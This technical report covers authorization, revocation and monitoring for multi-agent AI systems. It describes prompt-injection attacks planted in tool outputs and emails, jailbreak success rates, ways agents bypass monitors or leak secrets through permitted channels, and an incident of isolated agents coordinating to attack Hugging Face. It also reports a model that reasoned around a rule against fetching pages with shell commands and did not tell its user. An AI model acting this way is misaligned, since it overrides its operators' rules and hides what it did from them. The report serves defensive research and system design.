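Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings and describes this as a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but the comparison is with a one-hour token that nobody rechecks. A service that checks with the issuer at every use would apply a revocation sooner than the heartbeat whenever the network works, so the heartbeat's advantage is during an outage.

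In a test with live agents, Deochake killed an orchestrator while five workers using GPT-4o mini kept calling tools. With one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the next 45 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. A worker with a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors kept trying, but all ten of its attempts failed. In a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels, killing the top agent stopped the other 48 within 16 seconds, against a bound of 20. One smaller stress test took 8.16 seconds against a bound of 8, which Deochake counts as a pass.

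A hijacked O keeps producing heartbeats until somebody notices and shuts it down. A thief with O's heartbeat key can produce them too, and stopping the thief requires a message to every service. Lost heartbeats can also cause services to refuse legitimate agents. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests, but an outage of about 40 seconds would stop every child at once.

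Cutting off one child looks less reliable than shutting down the parent. In Deochake's method, O stops sending heartbeats to that child. But O signs the same heartbeat for all its children, so an excluded R could get a copy from P and carry on. In deeper chains, an intermediate agent that is still running could keep signing heartbeats for its own children after O has stopped, because the paper's checking procedure covers only the immediate parent. To prevent this, a service has to check a heartbeat from every level, so the number of signatures it must verify grows with the depth of the chain.

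### The theft of the Drift tokens

All these delays begin when somebody decides to revoke, but the time before that decision can be far longer. Drift is an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so Drift had OAuth tokens for their accounts. In August 2025 attackers stole these tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and that the attackers had used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August.

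Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had "proactively revoked connections between Drift and Salesforce", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*. The announcement came twelve days after the first known theft and two days after the last, so the revocation may have prevented further theft but could not protect the data already taken.

It was also too narrow. On 28 August, 20 days after the theft began, Google's investigators added to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that the attackers had also compromised tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection. They advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

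SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) explains that the attackers used working tokens, not a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. They searched the exported data for further secrets, such as keys for Amazon's cloud and Snowflake databases. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those keys, so their owners had to replace them separately. Short access token lifetimes would not have helped much either, because the attackers also had refresh tokens. *L* in the formula therefore has to be the lifetime of the refresh token.

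### Cutting off a single agent

Automatic detection can cut the delay from twelve days to less than a minute, at least in a laboratory. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) planted a fake credential that no legitimate agent had a reason to use. Any agent that used it lost access for 15 minutes.

In one test on Google Cloud, five attacking agents and one legitimate agent each had their own signed identity. Three of the attackers used a fake credential between 39 and 59 seconds after receiving it. The gateway immediately cut each of them off and refused their 58 later requests, while the other agents kept their access. The gateway could not have cut off only those three if the agents had shared an identity.

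In another run, the legitimate agent made the same mistake. Its prompt contained the correct key, but it found the planted one, used that instead and lost access. A person with a working key would have little reason to do this, but a language model may use whatever credential looks useful. Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse.

These were single runs with small models. The attackers in the first test also kept requesting a web address that did not exist, so their failure to steal anything is weak evidence that the defence works. In a more controlled test of 60 sessions, removing the real security hole stopped every theft, with or without the trap. The trap did help to identify the attacker.

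Cutting off agents also achieves little if their replacements receive the same access. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal security tests, agents that were supposed to be isolated used shared credentials to turn a software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

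### Work that outlives its token

Even if every service refuses P's token from 17:10, work that P started earlier may continue. Zhu and Wang describe several ways this can happen. P may have scheduled a payment at 17:08 for 18:00, and the payment service may check P's authority only when it accepts the job. P may have set up a callback that triggers a payment when a supplier's system sends a message. P may have reserved money that the service can release without another check. C may have exchanged its token for a new one that does not depend on the old one.

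Agent frameworks offer controls for cancelling a run, setting a time limit or pausing for a person's approval. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these controls stop further actions in six frameworks, using small programs that recorded exactly when an action took effect. The tests used no language model, because the controls are part of the framework.

| Failure | What happens | Where Khan found it |
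|---|---|---|
| Leak during approval | The run pauses for approval, but a parallel action goes ahead | LangGraph (Python and JavaScript), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
| Repeated action | After approval, the framework repeats an action it had already completed | LangGraph (Python and JavaScript) |
| Action after cancellation | The user sees that the run has ended, and then the action takes effect | All six, including CrewAI |
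| Action after a time limit | The framework or host program reports a timeout, and then the action takes effect | LangGraph (Python and JavaScript), Microsoft Agent Framework |

CrewAI has no approval step before an action, so the first failure cannot occur there. But when an action runs past its time limit, the caller has to keep waiting and the action still takes effect.

In the five Python frameworks, tools acted after cancellation when they ran on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt. The three frameworks Khan tested with Python's cancellable style of code stopped cleanly. In JavaScript, even ordinary asynchronous code kept running after cancellation. A user who presses "cancel" cannot tell which kind of code a tool uses.

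Whether an action can take effect before it is approved depends on how the developer arranges the steps. Suppose P asks Alice to approve a new supplier and, in a parallel branch, pays that supplier. The payment goes through while she is deciding, so refusing would not stop it. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval step, in the same round, took effect during the pause, while none of the 363 placed after it did. Developers can avoid much of the danger by placing the payment after the approval.

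Khan then had four live models plan three tasks that tend to produce the parallel arrangement. Actions leaked in 215 of 1,200 LangGraph runs. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for Llama 3.3 70B, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. The action leaked every time a model produced the parallel plan, as expected from the test's design. It is less clear how often models produce such plans in ordinary work. On a standard set of customer service tasks, two models never combined an action needing approval with a harmless lookup in the 71 batches where this was possible. However, GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches.

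Khan also found 13 public reports of related problems, mostly from LangGraph users. The reports cover repeated actions, failed cancellations and confusion over several simultaneous approvals. None describes an action that took effect while the user was still deciding, so the reports do not confirm that this happens in practice, though such cases may go unnoticed.

The proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every consequential action must pass through. It holds an action until somebody decides on it, keeps blocking an action that has been rejected, refuses to release the same action twice, and refuses everything from a cancelled run. A late thread can still finish its calculations, but it cannot make the payment. In the same 1,200 live runs, SoundGate let no actions leak and also blocked the other failures in all six frameworks. In a further 20 customer service tasks, it released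 all 20 legitimate changes, typically delaying each by about a millisecond.

These results hold only for actions that go through the gate, so a developer who forgets to connect one tool leaves a way around it. Khan shows that operating system rules can close most such gaps by blocking a tool's other network connections. The gate cannot recall a payment it has already released, and if it is down, no actions can go ahead.

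### Proving that a task has stopped

SoundGate can block late actions from a cancelled run, but Alice may also want to know whether anything is still pending at D's company or in a supplier's queue. Zhu and Wang give a procedure for checking this. In the state she wants, which they call "root-scoped quiescence", a withdrawn root grant can no longer cause any new action, although work under other grants may continue.

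1. Alice's root grant has a version number, called an epoch. When she cancels, the company's ledger retires that epoch, so nobody can issue or widen authority under it. At the same moment, the ledger fixes the list of services to check and messages to account for.
2. Each service installs a fence, after which it refuses every action that depends on the retired epoch. It also issues a receipt for each relevant action that it accepted before the fence.
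3. A coordinator matches every message sent between services with a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire. Otherwise C's outgoing queue could look empty just after C sent a job, and D's incoming queue could look empty just before the job arrived.
4. The procedure answers "yes" if everything has stopped, "no" if it finds something still active, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing.

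Waiting alone never turns "indeterminate" into "yes". A "yes" does not undo earlier actions, so a payment that the service accepted before its fence may still complete.

Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases, and each ended as they had specified in advance.

| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | The late action took effect |
| Retired epoch but no fence | 1 | The late action took effect, and the answer was "no" |
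| Retired epoch and fence | 2 | The service refused the late action: "yes" |
| Restart, or a process with outdated information, after the fence | 2 | The service refused the late action: "yes" |
| Work switched to another valid grant | 1 | "Yes" |
| Two actions accepted before the fence, each with a receipt | 1 | "Yes" |
| Unfinished work or a message in transit | 2 | "No" |
| A service that reveals too little, or a missing fence | 2 | "Indeterminate" |
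| Repeated requests, incomplete authority or invalid message records | 4 | Handled as the rules require |

The first three rows are the most informative because they use the same late action. Neither acknowledging the cancellation nor retiring the epoch stopped it, but adding a fence did. All the tests ran on a local ledger with simulated actions, so they show that the program follows its rules but don't show whether real services can supply the evidence it needs.

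Getting that evidence will probably be the main difficulty. The procedure assumes that the list of services is complete, that each one installs a fence, and that none gives false evidence. If D's company will not reveal its queue, Alice's answer stays "indeterminate", however careful her own company is. That could easily be the usual answer for a task that uses many outside services. It would still be more useful than a false "yes", because it identifies the companies to call.

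Liu, Yu and Zhang's monitor applies a more limited test. It reports success if every listed gateway has confirmed the revocation and no forbidden action has taken effect by the end of a chosen period. If that period is ten minutes and D has a job scheduled for the next morning, the monitor could report success, while Zhu and Wang's procedure would return "no" or "indeterminate". But the monitor needs less cooperation, and Liu, Yu and Zhang tested it with a real identity server and real files and databases. It seems practical for tools that act immediately, but scheduled payments need Zhu and Wang's more complete check.

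### Results that other agents have already used

Neither method deals with agents that act on bad information under their own authority. If O has already passed R's false invoice to P, revoking R's token does not stop P from paying it. Zhan and colleagues measured this in a smart-home service, where a planning agent gave a faulty schedule to an assistant that controlled a lamp. When they raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant had started work and blocked the planner's output, the assistant still sent 13 faulty commands on average, the same number as with no intervention. Clearing the queue would not have helped either, because nearly all the commands that could still have been prevented did not yet exist when the alarm came.

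Their system, AIRLOCK, records which agents have read which outputs. After an alarm, it uses these records to trace which agents were affected, then pauses them or withdraws selected permissions. In this test, it blocked every faulty lamp command without disturbing a separate agent that controlled other devices, but so did stopping the assistant's whole team. AIRLOCK could also withdraw only the assistant's permission to control the lamp and let it keep answering questions, but about 33 of those answers then relied on the faulty schedule. Alice could similarly hold every payment that depends on R's report while P continues with the rest, but only if her company recorded, before the alarm, which invoices came from R.

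## Checking limits outside the model

A $500 cap, a cancellation and a hold on suspicious payments all need some program that can refuse P's requests. If P's own model decides whether to refuse, an attacker who hijacks the model can make it approve requests it should block.

Dantuluri and Sundi's test assumes that an attacker writes everything the model outputs, which also limits what a check may rely on. *Agenra* (2026) presents a policy language that lets an agent request tool calls but not change the policy or issue approvals. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a stricter check that gives no weight to anything the model writes, including claims of authority inside a tool call. This check takes the permitted destination from the tool's registration and the purpose from the active task. If P wrote "Alice has approved this" in a payment's notes, the decision would stay the same.

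Security engineers call a check a reference monitor if every call passes through it, the agent cannot alter it, and people can analyse and test its rules. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies these three classical properties to a proxy between a model and its tools. It is hard to guarantee that every call passes through the proxy, because an agent with a shell and a stray key often has another route to its tools.

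### How far training gets

AI companies also train their models to rank instructions, so that Alice's request outranks a line in a stranger's email. The results have improved quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results on a benchmark of hidden instructions from public hacking competitions, maintained by the AI security testing company Gray Swan. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In September, on a larger set of attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. A single try against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time.

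This matters for Alice because the stranger's $450 invoice is within P's authority, so a model that recognises the trick may be all that stops the payment. But a low success rate doesn't cap the number of successful attacks, because attackers can keep trying. If an email fools 0.1% of the agents that read it, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 companies can expect about one success. Anthropic wrote of an earlier model that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk, and OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge.

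The rate also depends on the attacker. In September, Anthropic reported results for a stronger automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. With 200 tries per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5. Anthropic considers these conditions far more favorable to the attacker than real ones, since a real attacker rarely knows the target so well or gets so many tries.

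The attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 only when a safety filter had diverted the request to the older Opus 4.8. It failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is good evidence for the newer model's training, but a company using the product would still have been exposed, because it does not control which model answers each request.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the most optimistic result. In Anthropic's July tests of agents that use a web browser, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios when it had extra safeguards, including a classifier that inspects the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. Without these safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. The best result therefore depended partly on a check outside the model, although a classifier can make mistakes that a fixed rule would not.

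A model can also break a rule when nobody is attacking it. During Anthropic's internal use of Opus 5, a near-final version had instructions not to fetch web pages with shell commands. When its normal tool could not open a page, it considered the rule, reasoned its way around it, fetched the page with a shell command and did not tell the user. A sandbox that blocked the connection would have stopped the fetch regardless of the model's reasoning. Surapani and colleagues argue more generally that training a model to obey relies on the model to enforce its own limits.

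### The same attacks with and without a monitor

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared the two approaches. They gave 13 tasks to two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and planted instructions in what the models read. They tested each defence against 156 attacks per model. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the smaller model.

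| Defence | Model proposed the attacker's action | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67%, 86% | 66%, 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65%, 55% | 65%, 55% |
| Warning, with untrusted text marked | 47%, 42% | 42%, 40% |
| Untrusted text marked, plus a detector | 12%, 0% | 10%, 0% |
| Monitor that checks only the tool's name | 63%, 88% | 42%, 67% |
| Monitor that also checks arguments carefully | 67%, 81% | 9%, 22% |
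| Monitor with permissions for the specific task | 64%, 84% | 1%, 8% |

The models were no harder to fool with the strictest monitor in place, but it stopped nearly everything they proposed. All the attacks that got past it came from one task, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a report. The agent was allowed to write that report, so its permission covered the misuse, as in the $450 case.

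With the larger model, the detector stopped every attack and did better than the monitor. The detector was the same model, prompted separately to look for planted instructions. This result contradicts the researchers' assumption, in a simulation, that a persistent attacker would eventually get past any such defence. But they wrote the attacks in advance, and nobody tuned one to fool the detector. The warning in the prompt was clearly weak. They estimate that an attacker with ten tries would beat it 91% of the time with the smaller model and 85% with the larger.

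A monitor's effectiveness depends on how carefully it checks each tool call. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 effective variants of their attacks, many of which disguised an argument, for example by adding a second recipient to an email or writing a file path that leads out of the permitted folder. A monitor that checked only tool names would admit 27 variants, one with simple argument checks would admit 18, one with careful checks would admit 6, and the task-specific monitor would admit 1. The test with live models showed no such gap between simple and careful checks, because its attacks did not use disguises.

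The monitor also caught ordinary mistakes. With no attack and no monitor, the smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40% of runs. The strictest monitor reduced this to zero, and the share of tasks completed rose from 50% to 71%.

### Where to put the check

Alice's company could place an enforcement point in the program that runs the agents, in a wrapper around each tool, in a gateway that several tools share, in the operating system, or in the payment service. Surapani and colleagues compare these places, which differ in what information is available and in how an agent might get around the check.

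| Place | What it can check | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Alice's request, the hand-overs and what each agent has read | Control over calls that take another route |
| Tool wrapper | The tool's arguments, such as payee and amount | The source of those arguments, and any hidden effects of the tool |
| Gateway | The token, the operation and its target | Alice's task, unless the token describes it |
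| Operating-system sandbox | Files, network connections and running programs | The meaning of a permitted connection |
| The service itself | The final operation and the current state of the account | Often everything except whose credential arrived |

A check has the most information about the task when it runs near the model, but it also has the least power to enforce its decision there. Placing it near the resource makes it hard to avoid, though it may then have little information about why the request arrived.

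Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address, and the assistant tries to email them.

A guard that inspects the model's proposed calls can block the email, but it cannot detect that the address came from the invitation unless other software supplies that history. A sub-agent that calls the mail tool directly also bypasses this guard. A wrapper around the mail tool can forbid outside recipients, but it cannot distinguish this email from one the user wanted. A gateway that receives a valid token for sending mail must either block all outside mail or let this email through. Only a guard in the runtime, with a record of what the assistant has read, can refuse the email because its address came from the invitation. If an email never goes through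 the runtime, only the mail service can reliably refuse it.

Surapani and colleagues conclude that a company needs several layers. Narrowed tokens reduce the trade-off because they carry part of the task's context to the resource, where the check is strongest. If the token allowed only reading the calendar, the gateway could refuse the email without any information about the invitation. But a token does not record what the agents have read.

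The check can still use some of that history. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the values in a call with the output of the tool they should have come from, and refuses the call if that tool has not yet run. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a caterer's invoice with an altered bank account. The payment rule requires an account from the company's vendor records, so it rejects an account number taken from the email, however convincing the email is. This would protect Alice against a changed account number, provided nobody has tampered with the records.

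A restriction must also mean the same thing at every layer. Zhou and Zhang point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) that permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to anyone. A sandbox that lets R connect to the mail service, for instance, cannot by itself distinguish reading an invoice from forwarding it. They also describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the exact object a request refers to before deciding whether to allow it, then checks that the operation reaches the same object. Without this check, "March invoices" could refer to one folder when the monitor approves the request and another when R opens it.

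### The grant and the check in DelegateGuard

DelegateGuard, which Tran-Truong and colleagues presented in October 2026, is a reference monitor built for delegation. It checks tool calls, messages between agents, writes to shared memory and requests to create new agents. Each agent's authority is a grant with seven parts:

*grant = ⟨holder, purpose, labels, operations, sinks, depth, revoked⟩*

Labels describe the kinds of data the agent may carry, and sinks are the places it may send that data. The monitor gives the agent a capability that refers to its grant. The table shows a grant that would suit R and the condition each part places on an action.

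| Part | R's grant | The monitor allows an action only if |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | R | R is the agent proposing it |
| Purpose | invoices/fetch | Its stated purpose is this one or a branch of it |
| Labels | Supplier invoice | The grant lists every label on the data |
| Operations | Read, send | The grant lists the operation |
| Sinks | The orchestrator | The grant lists the destination |
| Depth | 0 | No condition, but R cannot create a grant for another agent |
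| Revoked | No | Neither this grant nor any grant above it has ended |

All the conditions must hold. If a planted instruction tells R to send an invoice to an outside address, the monitor blocks the message because the orchestrator is R's only sink. The monitor doesn't check whether the instruction was malicious.

A child grant must fall within the grant of the agent that creates it, as judged by the kind of comparison described earlier for tokens, and must have a smaller depth. Root grants come from a trusted program called the adapter. The monitor applies the relevant test before every new grant and every movement of data, so anything it allows has a complete chain of active grants back to the user. The proof, by induction over the events, covers only those that reach the monitor, so Tran-Truong and colleagues also recommend blocking the agents' direct network connections.

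### Forty-five attacks

The benchmark has five workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising a contract, reviewing code and updating customer records. In each attacked case, Tran-Truong and colleagues planted instructions in a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. The instructions were meant to make an agent commit one of three violations: sending data to a forbidden destination, creating a child agent with more authority than its own, or acting after a revocation. That gives 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacked cases, each with a harmless counterpart.

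In the first test, a script proposed the actions. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless actions. The test's design guaranteed this result if the code worked as specified, because each attack broke one of the written conditions. As the researchers acknowledge, the result shows that the code matches its specification. DelegateGuard also scored perfectly on 517,401 emails from the former energy company Enron, but it never examined their text, so this mainly shows that it can handle that many messages.

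Two models then replaced the script. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the action the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. DelegateGuard blocked every one of these proposals. Both models are small, so how often they complied is weak evidence of how a model like Fable 5.1 would behave. The blocking result does carry over, because the monitor makes the same decision whichever model proposes the action.

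In a longer test, Qwen2.5-7B agents exchanged messages and could try once more after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without the monitor and in 9 of 45 with it. Those nine leaks were all in code review, where the agent's legitimate job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. With the monitor, the agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks. In one case, an agent tried the same forbidden address again after a refusal, and the monitor refused it again.

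### Comparison with simpler checks

A much simpler check prevents leaks equally well, so the fall from 0.844 to 0.20 is weaker evidence for capabilities than it looks. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with three alternatives. An allowlist permits any action whose destination is on a fixed list. Label-flow control restricts which kinds of data may go to which destinations. An output monitor searches whatever an agent sends for the secret itself. They ran two comparisons, one using 26 attacks designed to stay within an agent's authority where possible and the other using complete workflows with scripted agents.

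| Check | Leaks in 26 attacks | Harmless actions blocked, out of 5 | Leak rate in complete workflows | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 0.73 | 100% |
| Allowlist | 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Label-flow control | 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0 | 4 | 0.00 | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |

DelegateGuard outperformed an allowlist in two further tests. In five cases, an agent tried to finish its normal work after the user had cancelled the task. In another five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. The allowlist let all ten through because the destination was still on the list, while DelegateGuard refused them all. Label-flow control on its own does not record who holds a permission or who granted it, so it cannot catch an agent that acts after a cancellation or creates a child agent with more authority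 than its own.

These results, too, follow from what each check records. They show which attacks each method can address, but not how often those attacks happen. An allowlist may be nearly as good for a company whose agents never delegate, but the difference matters to Alice because her agents do, and she may cancel a task halfway through.

In the 26-attack test, the five refusals of wrong data relied on labels that Tran-Truong and colleagues let the agents declare themselves. A hijacked agent can declare no labels and pass the label condition, because the empty set is a subset of every set. In DelegateGuard's design, the software that fetches data attaches the labels, and agents cannot remove them. The labels protect data only if trusted software attaches them and they survive each time an agent rewrites the data.

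### A secret in a permitted message

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that no check of this kind can prevent the leaks in code review, so the leaks are not a mistake in the program. The proposition covers monitors that decide by holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, and that ignore a message's content and length. If such a monitor permits messages to a destination that outsiders can observe, an agent can send a secret there.

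The proof compares two review comments. The first is harmless, and the monitor permits it. The second differs only in its text, which gives the details of a security flaw that the company has not yet announced. The agent, stated purpose, labels, operation, destination and grants are the same for both. The monitor's decision depends only on these, so it must permit the second comment as well. Anyone who can see that comment can then read the secret.

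Any token or allowlist described so far that ignores content cannot stop an agent from leaking information in text it is allowed to write. Suppose that suppliers can read a short reference on each payment, and that the payment service checks only the payee and the amount. A hijacked P could pay one supplier a correct $400 and put another supplier's prices in the reference. Narrowing P's token further would not help as long as P could still make that payment and write the reference.

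The assumption that the labels stay the same matters because, if trusted software labelled the flaw as embargoed and the review agent's grant excluded that label, the monitor would refuse the comment. But in this benchmark the agent's job was to write about an embargoed flaw, so its grant had to include the label. One could therefore blame the task as much as the monitor, since somebody decided that an agent should both handle a secret and write in public.

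Further tests fit the proposition. In three more workflows with destinations that outsiders could observe, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data through DelegateGuard. When the researchers treated every legitimate destination as internal, the leaks fell to zero.

### What it costs to inspect the content

The output monitor stopped every leak because it inspected the content. But it also blocked four of the five harmless actions, and agents finished only 20% of their legitimate tasks in complete workflows. The blocked messages contained confidential material that was supposed to reach the user or an internal record. A summary of a confidential contract has to include some of its content, and a check that only detects confidential material can't determine whether the recipient is entitled to it.

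DelegateGuard has the opposite weakness, since it can identify the permitted reader but not the secret. It would make sense to use capabilities to control where data may go and to inspect content only on channels that outsiders can observe. That should avoid most of the false alarms, because the four blocked messages were all going to legitimate readers. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend this combination but leave it for future work, so its overhead is unknown.

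The secret was also easy for their output monitor to detect, because the researchers had planted a known marker in it. Real secrets have no such marker, and an agent can reword them. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* recognises protected data and certain values derived from it, but not arbitrary paraphrases. A person can recognise a paraphrase, but would have to read every comment before it appears.

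How much defences reduce task completion can also depend on the model. In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests without attacks, marking untrusted text and adding a detector reduced the smaller model's completed tasks from 50% to 37%, though with 78 runs per defence some of that drop may be chance. The larger model completed nearly every task with or without them.

### One convenient address

All these checks enforce the root grant as written. Tran-Truong and colleagues kept DelegateGuard unchanged and introduced errors into the root grants and labels. With minimal grants, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. When they added one outside web address to the permitted destinations, as somebody might for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded.

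The monitor worked correctly in all 30 cases, because sending data to that address was now permitted, and so was creating a child that could send data there. The monitor stopped only the 15 attacks that relied on revoked authority. Attenuation did not help either, because a child's grant can include the address once the parent's does.

Other errors did less harm. A missing permission to send data, or a wrong label that the grant did not cover, let no attack through but blocked all 45 harmless actions, so somebody would notice it on the first day. Extra labels, an extra operation and extra depth changed nothing, but only because no attack in the benchmark used them. The extra address is more dangerous because all the legitimate work still succeeds, so nobody has a reason to look for the error.

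A policy that lists restrictions can also be dangerous if it omits one. *Agenra* notes that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, a missing rule left the action unrestricted. With a hijacked model, the average harm on their ten-point scale was 0.69 when every rule was present and 1.62 when each rule had a one-in-five chance of being absent. The scale and the attacker are assumptions, so only the direction of the difference means much. DelegateGuard avoids this problem by refusing anything that the grant does not list.

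Whoever writes the root grant therefore has more influence over what can leave the company than any agent further down the chain. Surapani and colleagues object to letting O's model write the grant from Alice's request, because the model would be setting its own limits. They suggest ready-made templates for common tasks, or a proposed grant that the user can approve, narrow or reject. *Trident* uses a separate model to write the rules before any agent has read untrusted text. If the rules don't cover a later call, the system prompts the user rather than that model, because otherwise the agent could get new rules by requesting them.

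Templates also need care, because an address included in one for convenience affects every task that uses that template. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend that any new outside destination require the user's confirmation or an organisational rule, and that the adapter keep a signed log of the grants it issues. Confirmation is only useful if Alice understands what she is approving. Surapani and colleagues propose that an approval request show the operation, the destination, the data and the sources that influenced the request, and let the user narrow the permission as well as accept or refuse it. A question such as "Allow R to send supplier invoices to this outside address until 18:00?" gives Alice a fair chance of noticing that R has no reason to send them there.

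## Limits on depth, numbers and total spending

Even if Alice's root grant is exactly right and a monitor checks every request, her agents can together spend more than she allowed. Suppose O creates four sub-agents, each of those creates four more, and each of those creates another four. O then has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 descendants. If each has a token for up to $500 in total, no token exceeds its parent's limit or O's limit of $5,000, but together the 84 agents are allowed to spend up to $42,000.

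The subset rule allows this because it compares a child only with its parent, not with its siblings. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that two children can hold the same narrow permission and both spend the last dollar of a budget. Even with only one agent, a limit on single operations doesn't cap the total. *Matoi* (2026) gives the example of two refunds that each respect a $100 limit but together exceed a $100 limit on the total. Surapani and colleagues name limiting such totals as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

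So far the documented losses are mostly bills for model use. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns from public bug reports on 21 agent frameworks. The collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is, because Khan searched for overruns. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

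### Splitting, counting and reserving

There are three main ways to enforce a total, and a company can combine them.

| Method | Can an agent spend while cut off from the network's other services? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split the budget among the children | Yes, up to its own share | Money sits idle with agents that don't need it |
| Keep one counter at the service | No | Every payment has to reach the counter |
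| Reserve the maximum cost before each action | Only from a share that nobody else can spend | High estimates and lost replies tie up money |

**Splitting.** Ye and Tan require the children's budgets to add up to no more than the parent's:

*b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ b(parent)*

They found no violations in 50 runs of a three-agent workflow. They also compared eight agent frameworks. All eight could limit the number of steps and the running time, but none had a rule like this.

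When a parent gives part of its budget to a sub-agent, its own budget should shrink by the same amount. If O has $5,000 and gives P $3,000, only $2,000 should remain for O and its other children. Giving P a narrower token doesn't ensure this, because O keeps its original token, so the deduction has to be recorded elsewhere. Dividing a budget equally can also leave each agent with too little to be useful. If 84 agents split $5,000, each gets about $60, and none can pay a $400 invoice even though the total would cover it.

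**Counting.** The payment service could instead keep one total for everything that derives from Alice's grant. This seems simplest for her, since all her payments go through one service. The service has to check the balance and subtract the payment in a single step, or two agents may both find the last $500 available. In Khan's test of this kind of race, a counter exceeded its limit in all 30 runs without a lock, and never with one. Khan also wrote a budget type in the programming language Rust that stops a program from compiling if it spends the same share twice. It kept within the limit no better than the locked counter, but it doesn't rely on the programmer remembering the lock.

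A counter is harder to run if several services accept payments. Suppose $500 remains and two services lose their connection to each other. Neither can tell whether the other has spent the money, so if each pays whenever the money might still be there, both will pay. Zhu and Wang use this argument to show that a service can safely keep spending while disconnected only if it received an exclusive share of the budget beforehand.

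Checking a token offline cannot enforce a limit on total spending. The token's limits are fixed, but the remaining balance changes with every payment, wherever it is made, and a service can get the current balance only by communicating with another system.

Some costs are unknown until an action finishes. If a monitor checks the budget only between model calls, a single call can exceed the budget before the next check. To prevent this, a system can reserve the most a call could cost, then release what the call didn't use. Khan's default estimates reserved four to six times the actual cost. More exact estimates came close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds to each call. An invoice's amount is known in advance, so P can reserve exactly that amount.

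Lost replies are more dangerous. Suppose two payers each have $500 of a $1,000 budget, and the second has spent its share. The first sends a $500 payment but receives no reply. O assumes the payment failed and gives the $500 to the second payer, which spends it. Then the first payment goes through, and the agents have spent $1,500. Waiting longer before reassigning the money does not solve this, because O cannot tell a slow payment from a failed one.

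Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until the service confirms that the payment succeeded, or that it did not happen and can no longer happen. Without either confirmation, the money stays unavailable, possibly forever. They tested the design by exhaustively checking small cases and by crashing two database programs in the middle of operations. They did not test it with a live payment service.

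An agent with two parents could count the same money twice. If R and P each give C a $100 share, C has $200 only if the shares are separate sums. If both shares refer to the same $100 of O's money, C has only $100. Zhu and Wang allow an agent to combine shares only after checking that they do not overlap.

### Calls, rows and agents

The same arithmetic applies to other limits. If each of the 84 agents may send ten requests a minute, the mail service may receive 840. If each may export 100 customer records, 8,400 may leave the company. Ye and Tan give each agent separate budgets for model use, tool calls, searches, time and money, and stop the agent when any budget runs out.

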